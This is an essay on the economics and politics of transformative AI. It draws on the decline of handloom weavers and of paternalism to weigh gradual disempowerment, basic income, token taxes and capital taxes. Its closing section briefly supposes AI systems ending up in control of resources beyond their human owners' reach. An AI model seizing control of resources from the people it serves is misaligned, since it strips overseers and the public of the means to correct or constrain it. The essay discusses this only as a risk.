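Machines at first made weavers better off. In the late eighteenth century, spinning machines produced so much cheap yarn that merchants needed thousands more people to weave it by hand. Then the weavers' pay collapsed. A parliamentary committee calculated how many pounds of flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver could buy with a week's earnings. The average for the four foods fell from 281 pounds in 1797–1804 to 103 pounds in 1818–25.

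Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the fall in handloom weavers' pay to power looms and a shortage of other work. But in 1820 factories employed only about 11,000 weavers, compared with 240,000 who worked by hand, and the first power looms were hardly faster than handlooms. Overcrowding in the trade must explain much of the early fall, since the number of handloom weavers kept rising while their pay dropped. Power looms probably contributed more to the fall after 1820.

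Acemoglu and Johnson's broader point is still sound. Employers set pay according to what one more worker would add to output, and a machine can raise output per worker even as an extra worker adds almost nothing. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that workers shared widely in the gains only after about 1850. They credit new kinds of work on the railways, in heavy industry and in offices, along with wider voting rights and stronger unions. They want developers to build AI that creates new tasks for people instead of replacing them.

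A weaver's grandson could get a job on the railway because trains could not run without people. New tasks would not help displaced workers if machines could do those too. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) defines transformative AI as systems that could do every economically valuable task better than humans, though replacing people may take longer in physical work than in mental work.

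### How people could lose their leverage

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments and markets serve ordinary people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because neither can run without their work. They think we underrate this dependence because no society has ever been without it. As AI removes it, people could gradually lose influence without any AI system seizing power.

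In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) similarly argue that states and companies invest in people who bring in taxes or profits, or who could threaten their power. They expect AI to weaken both incentives, much as oil has in some states, and call this the intelligence curse.

A company that could rent an AI system for less than a wage would have little reason to hire anyone, let alone support a worker through a slump. Governments would feel the loss too, because they tax work heavily. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most a government can raise from labour taxes. If workers receive a share *s* of national income, and *ε* measures how strongly their taxable earnings respond to tax, the maximum share of national income is

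*s*/(1 + *εs*).

If *ε* is 0.5 and workers receive 60 per cent of national income, the government can raise at most 46 per cent of national income by taxing them. If their share falls to 10 per cent, it can raise less than 10 per cent. It would then have to tax AI companies instead, and would no longer gain much revenue by keeping its citizens healthy and educated.

Rulers also need people to enforce their orders. In 1795 some soldiers, who had to buy bread themselves, helped crowds set prices, and the government could not rely on its army. Autonomous weapons would have no such interest in the price of bread. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI surveillance could help a government stop protests before they grew, and that human officials now have some discretion over how they apply the law. The gentlemen who bargained with the Taunton crowd used such discretion to avoid a fight.

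In the patron-client model, the value of the client's work (*b*) and the cost of unrest (*r*) would both fall towards zero. Only the law and the owners' goodwill would then protect the poor. The law is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because someone has to enforce it, and a legislature that no longer needed its citizens might change it more readily.

Competition could push even well-meaning people in this direction. A company that kept its human staff might lose business to one that replaced them with AI. Drago and Laine argue that a country that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone an income could fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues think those who resist replacing people will eventually lose out to those who replace them.

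*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that technological progress will continue without interruption. The criticism has some historical support, since the poor of Permatang Buluh kept combine harvesters out for three seasons. But the combines eventually came, even though their owners had no army of machines and rival countries were not all buying combines too.

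### Why a minimum income gets cheaper

The blogger Scott Alexander offers a hopeful reply in *Open Thread 415* (2026). He points out that if the economy grew a hundredfold, others could keep people with no savings as well off as they are now by giving them 1 per cent of the wealth. Americans already redistribute about 2 per cent of income through charity and 25 per cent through government.

If AI systems greatly increase output, even a weak sense of duty could be enough to provide for the poor. Suppose a decent minimum for everyone costs 10 per cent of national output, and the rich refuse because they will give up no more than 2 per cent. If output grows tenfold, the same minimum costs 1 per cent, and they can pay for it without becoming any kinder. MacLeod of Dunvegan had to ruin himself to feed his tenants, but an owner of AI systems might hardly notice the expense.

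How much AI lowers the cost of supporting the poor depends on what people count as a decent minimum. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy in which AI lowers the pay of workers it can replace and raises the pay of workers it helps. Total output rises, so redistribution could leave everyone better off. But keeping the gap between the two groups steady requires taking a growing share of the wages of the workers AI helps.

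The table uses invented figures to compare these aims. It assumes that each group has the same number of workers and that taxes do not change how much anyone earns.

| Pay of a worker AI helps | Pay of a worker AI replaces | Tax on winners to keep the others at 50 | Tax on winners to keep the others at half their income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0% | 0% |
| 200 | 40 | 5% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 3% | 32% |

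As the economy grows, it gets cheaper to keep people at their old standard of living, but not to keep them at half the income of the winners. The Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, but Adam Smith counted a linen shirt as a necessity in Britain because a labourer would be ashamed to appear in public without one. People in a much richer society would probably want more than a 2026 income.

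### Land, energy and foreign aid

Some necessities could also become more expensive. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and that businesses might stop making goods for customers with little to spend. An Oxfordshire labourer could go hungry while corn left the county for people who would pay more, and the poor might similarly go without land or energy because data centres would pay more.

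Land and energy prices would have to rise very sharply to offset growth. Suppose output is 100 and the minimum costs 10, of which 3 goes on land and energy. Output then grows to 1,000, while other prices stay the same.

| Rise in land and energy prices | Cost of the minimum | Share of output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1% |
| Tenfold | 37 | 3.7% |
| 31-fold | 100 | 10% |
| Hundredfold | 307 | 30.7% |

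Land and energy would need to become 31 times as expensive, relative to other goods, before the minimum took as large a share of output as it did at the start. That seems unlikely for a long time, at least on average, but it is conceivable if AI companies cover the countryside with solar panels and data centres. People without an income would be in trouble much sooner, because they could not afford even a small increase unless someone paid it for them.

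Foreign aid is a better guide than charity at home to what the rich will give to people they do not need. In 2024 the main donor governments spent about 0.33 per cent of their national income on aid, partly for strategic reasons, and in 2025 the United States dismantled its main aid agency. If owners gave at the 2024 rate, output would have to grow about thirtyfold before they could pay for a minimum that costs 10 per cent of today's output. Aid on that scale has still saved a great many lives, and most of the people it helps have no vote in the donor countries.

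Alexander acknowledges that workers in the first industries to automate could have a very bad time before growth makes the economy rich enough to support them easily. He says this might be a large group.

### Inherited capital

Alexander also notes that anyone with $25,000 in shares would have $2.5 million after hundredfold growth, but this reassures only people who own shares. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) report that 42 per cent of Americans owned none in 2022, and that about a quarter had no wealth or owed more than they owned. Much of what poorer households own is housing, which Trammell and Patel expect to gain little from automation.

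Philip Trammell, an economist, and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, argue that full automation would remove an old check on inequality. When the rich build up more tools than workers can use, each tool earns less and workers become more valuable. If robots could use the tools, the rich could keep adding robots and tools, and nearly all income would eventually go to whoever owned the most at the start, saved the most and invested best, or to their heirs.

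The economist Thomas Piketty made a similar prediction for ordinary capitalism in 2013. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about an automated future. They recommend a steep tax on capital, especially on large inheritances, because people tend to care less about money they leave to heirs than about money they spend themselves.

Owners could respond to a higher capital tax by investing elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and when one raises its tax, she starts putting all her returns into the other. If her investments earn 5 per cent a year, it takes about a decade for the second country to have twice as much of her capital as the first. If they earn 100 per cent, it takes less than a year. A country with few workers could also attract factories that run themselves. Trammell and Patel therefore think a capital tax would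 need international agreement, but they are not very confident that countries would reach one.

### Votes and threats

Redistribution should become easier in one respect. Governments now worry that high taxes will discourage people from working or starting businesses. Trammell and Patel argue that this would matter much less if machines did the work, and that voters see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism* (2025), a reply to an essay by Laine, Alexander thought it "pretty likely" that voters would tax away fixed inequality. Voters who now accept billionaires as necessary for growth might stop doing so if billionaires lived forever and no longer worked.

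Their case assumes that people keep the vote. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, the poor won the vote because they could threaten a revolution. Trammell and Patel answer that people can have power through what they can destroy as well as what they produce. AI might give more people the means to do serious damage, perhaps with engineered viruses, and Trammell and Patel suggest that a society could find a safer way to spread this kind of power widely.

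The threat of releasing a virus is a strange foundation for a welfare state. Magistrates could buy off a crowd with cheap wheat because the crowd then went home, but no government could safely bargain with everyone who might release a virus. It would have a strong reason to watch everyone closely and keep dangerous tools to itself. Drago and Laine expect governments with advanced AI to spot nearly all serious threats, and they doubt that concessions made under threat would last.

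Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if voters get the government to pay most people's income, it can use the payments to control them and no longer needs their taxes. The example of pensioners is somewhat reassuring, because they already depend on the state for most of their income and have not lost their political influence. But the comparison is limited, because pensioners' children pay the taxes, and politicians still need human votes, officials and police.

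### Promises from the owners

Some people who may grow very rich from AI have promised to give away much of their wealth. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Alexander jokes that the worst outcome under a human oligarchy would be owning a moon in one of Dario Amodei's galaxies. Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has pledged 10 per cent of his wealth to less fortunate people. He has also written that he and Anthropic's other co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth.

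These pledges are much larger than ordinary charity, but even enormous fortunes provide little per person when divided among everyone. If all the shareholders of a $2 trillion AI company gave away their shares at that valuation, each American would receive a one-time payment of a little under $6,000. The founders would own only part of the company. Their giving could support a whole population only if the company became far more valuable or they concentrated on the poorest people.

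Recipients also have no way to enforce such promises, any more than the poor could enforce the charity that Burke expected of Christians. OpenAI, for example, once capped its investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest, and everything above the cap was to go to its non-profit parent. In October 2025 it completed a reorganisation that replaced the caps with ordinary shares and gave the non-profit about 26 per cent of the company. That stake may still do a great deal of good, but the public has lost its claim to most of any very large profits the company makes in future.

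### Taxes and public funds

Irwin and colleagues want governments to act before they lose the incentive to do so. They propose a token tax, a surcharge on the use of AI models. Tokens are the small pieces of text that models process, and companies already bill by the token. Under a 10 per cent tax, an AI company that charged a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents.

The companies that run the data centres would check the bills. They would try to count the tokens independently, and if that failed, they would charge a standard rate based on average use. As a last resort, they would inspect the model. Because the tax is due where people use the AI, poor countries that host no AI companies would collect some revenue too.

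The main weakness of the tax that Irwin and colleagues propose is that only final consumers would pay it. They limit it this way to avoid discouraging investment, and they explicitly exempt a chatbot that one business sells to another. An accountancy firm that replaced its staff with AI would therefore owe no tax on the AI. Governments would need to collect the money elsewhere, perhaps through a sales tax on the firm's services.

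Other proposals would give people a share of the capital. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects older statements by AI executives. In one, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calls for taxing capital instead of labour and distributing ownership directly to citizens. His 2021 essay proposed that large companies give a national fund shares worth 2.5 per cent of their value each year, and that the fund pay every adult. If citizens kept all the shares, they would own about 40 per cent of each company after twenty years. In another of the collected statements, Amodei expects a basic income to be only a small part of the solution.

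The United States has begun something similar on a tiny scale. Under a 2025 law, the government puts $1,000 in an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. If the account kept pace with hundredfold growth, it would be worth $100,000.

People can sell shares, just as many small owners sold the plots they received when Parliament enclosed the commons. The children of people who sold their shares would have neither capital nor work. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might have to limit how fast people can spend their capital. A fund that keeps the shares and pays people a yearly dividend avoids this problem, but politicians can cut the dividend, as happened in Alaska in 2016.

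In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues support a wealth tax and a basic income if AI causes mass unemployment. They also want limits on total resource use. Such limits would protect the environment but could make energy more expensive for households unless governments reserved a share for them, as Preston's market reserved its first hour for townspeople.

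### The effect on jobs so far

Most people still live by their work, but AI systems can do more and more of it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* cites an estimate by the research organisation METR that the length of tasks AI systems can do reliably doubles every seven months. But the paper calls the economic effects so far disappointing outside a few uses such as coding and telemarketing.

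The clearest signs of lost work are among the young. Irwin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which found that employment of early-career workers in the American jobs most exposed to AI fell by 16 per cent in relative terms. Experienced workers in those jobs saw no similar fall. Employers may have been hiring fewer beginners.

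Employers who stop hiring don't break a tie with any particular worker, so a young person who never gets a first job has no employer to blame. English farmers did much the same when they stopped hiring workers by the year.

Current wages are a poor guide to what happens later. Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible path on which wages rise while AI makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, then collapse as AI takes over the last of those tasks. The weavers' golden age ended in a similar way. But wages would probably also rise if AI never replaced most workers, so wage figures from the next few years may not show whether it will.

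### Where the comparison with the past breaks down

The historical comparison is most useful for thinking about voluntary help. Like the rich farmers of Kedah, owners of AI systems could sincerely believe they have a duty to help and still find excuses not to, particularly if they never meet the people who need it.

The history of paternalism's decline is less useful for predicting what happens when nobody's labour is needed, because no past elite could do without other people's labour. Sutherland's landlords replaced their tenants with sheep, but they still needed shepherds, mill workers to spin the wool, and officers and police to carry out the evictions. Colonel Gordon could ship people to Canada because there was land and work there. If machines did the work everywhere, unwanted people would have no other labour market to go to.

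The people who lost their work would also differ from the crofters of 1850. They would include lawyers, programmers and civil servants, many with savings, and in democracies they would start with a large majority of the votes. They could use those votes to secure property or an income guaranteed by law while governments still needed them. The crofters had no vote until long after their landlords had stopped needing them, so their defeat is weak evidence of what an organised majority could achieve by acting earlier.

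Several of the arguments for cheap generosity assume that the owners of AI systems will remain in charge of them. *On Owning Galaxies* rejects the idea that property rights would survive the arrival of AI far more capable than people, and ridicules plans to exchange AI shares for galaxies. If AI systems ended up controlling the resources, a tax on their human owners would be useless. Past owners were also always human, and no one could count on an AI system to feel shame in front of a hungry neighbour, as a person might.

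Developers have some influence over how AI systems behave, which the poor of Sedaka never had over Haji Kadir. They could try to train AI systems to care about everyone's welfare. Alexander doubts that companies would let AI follow its own moral judgement, because companies and governments would each rather have it obey them. He also thinks that letting AI do so might be unwise, since nobody can be sure that the training has worked.
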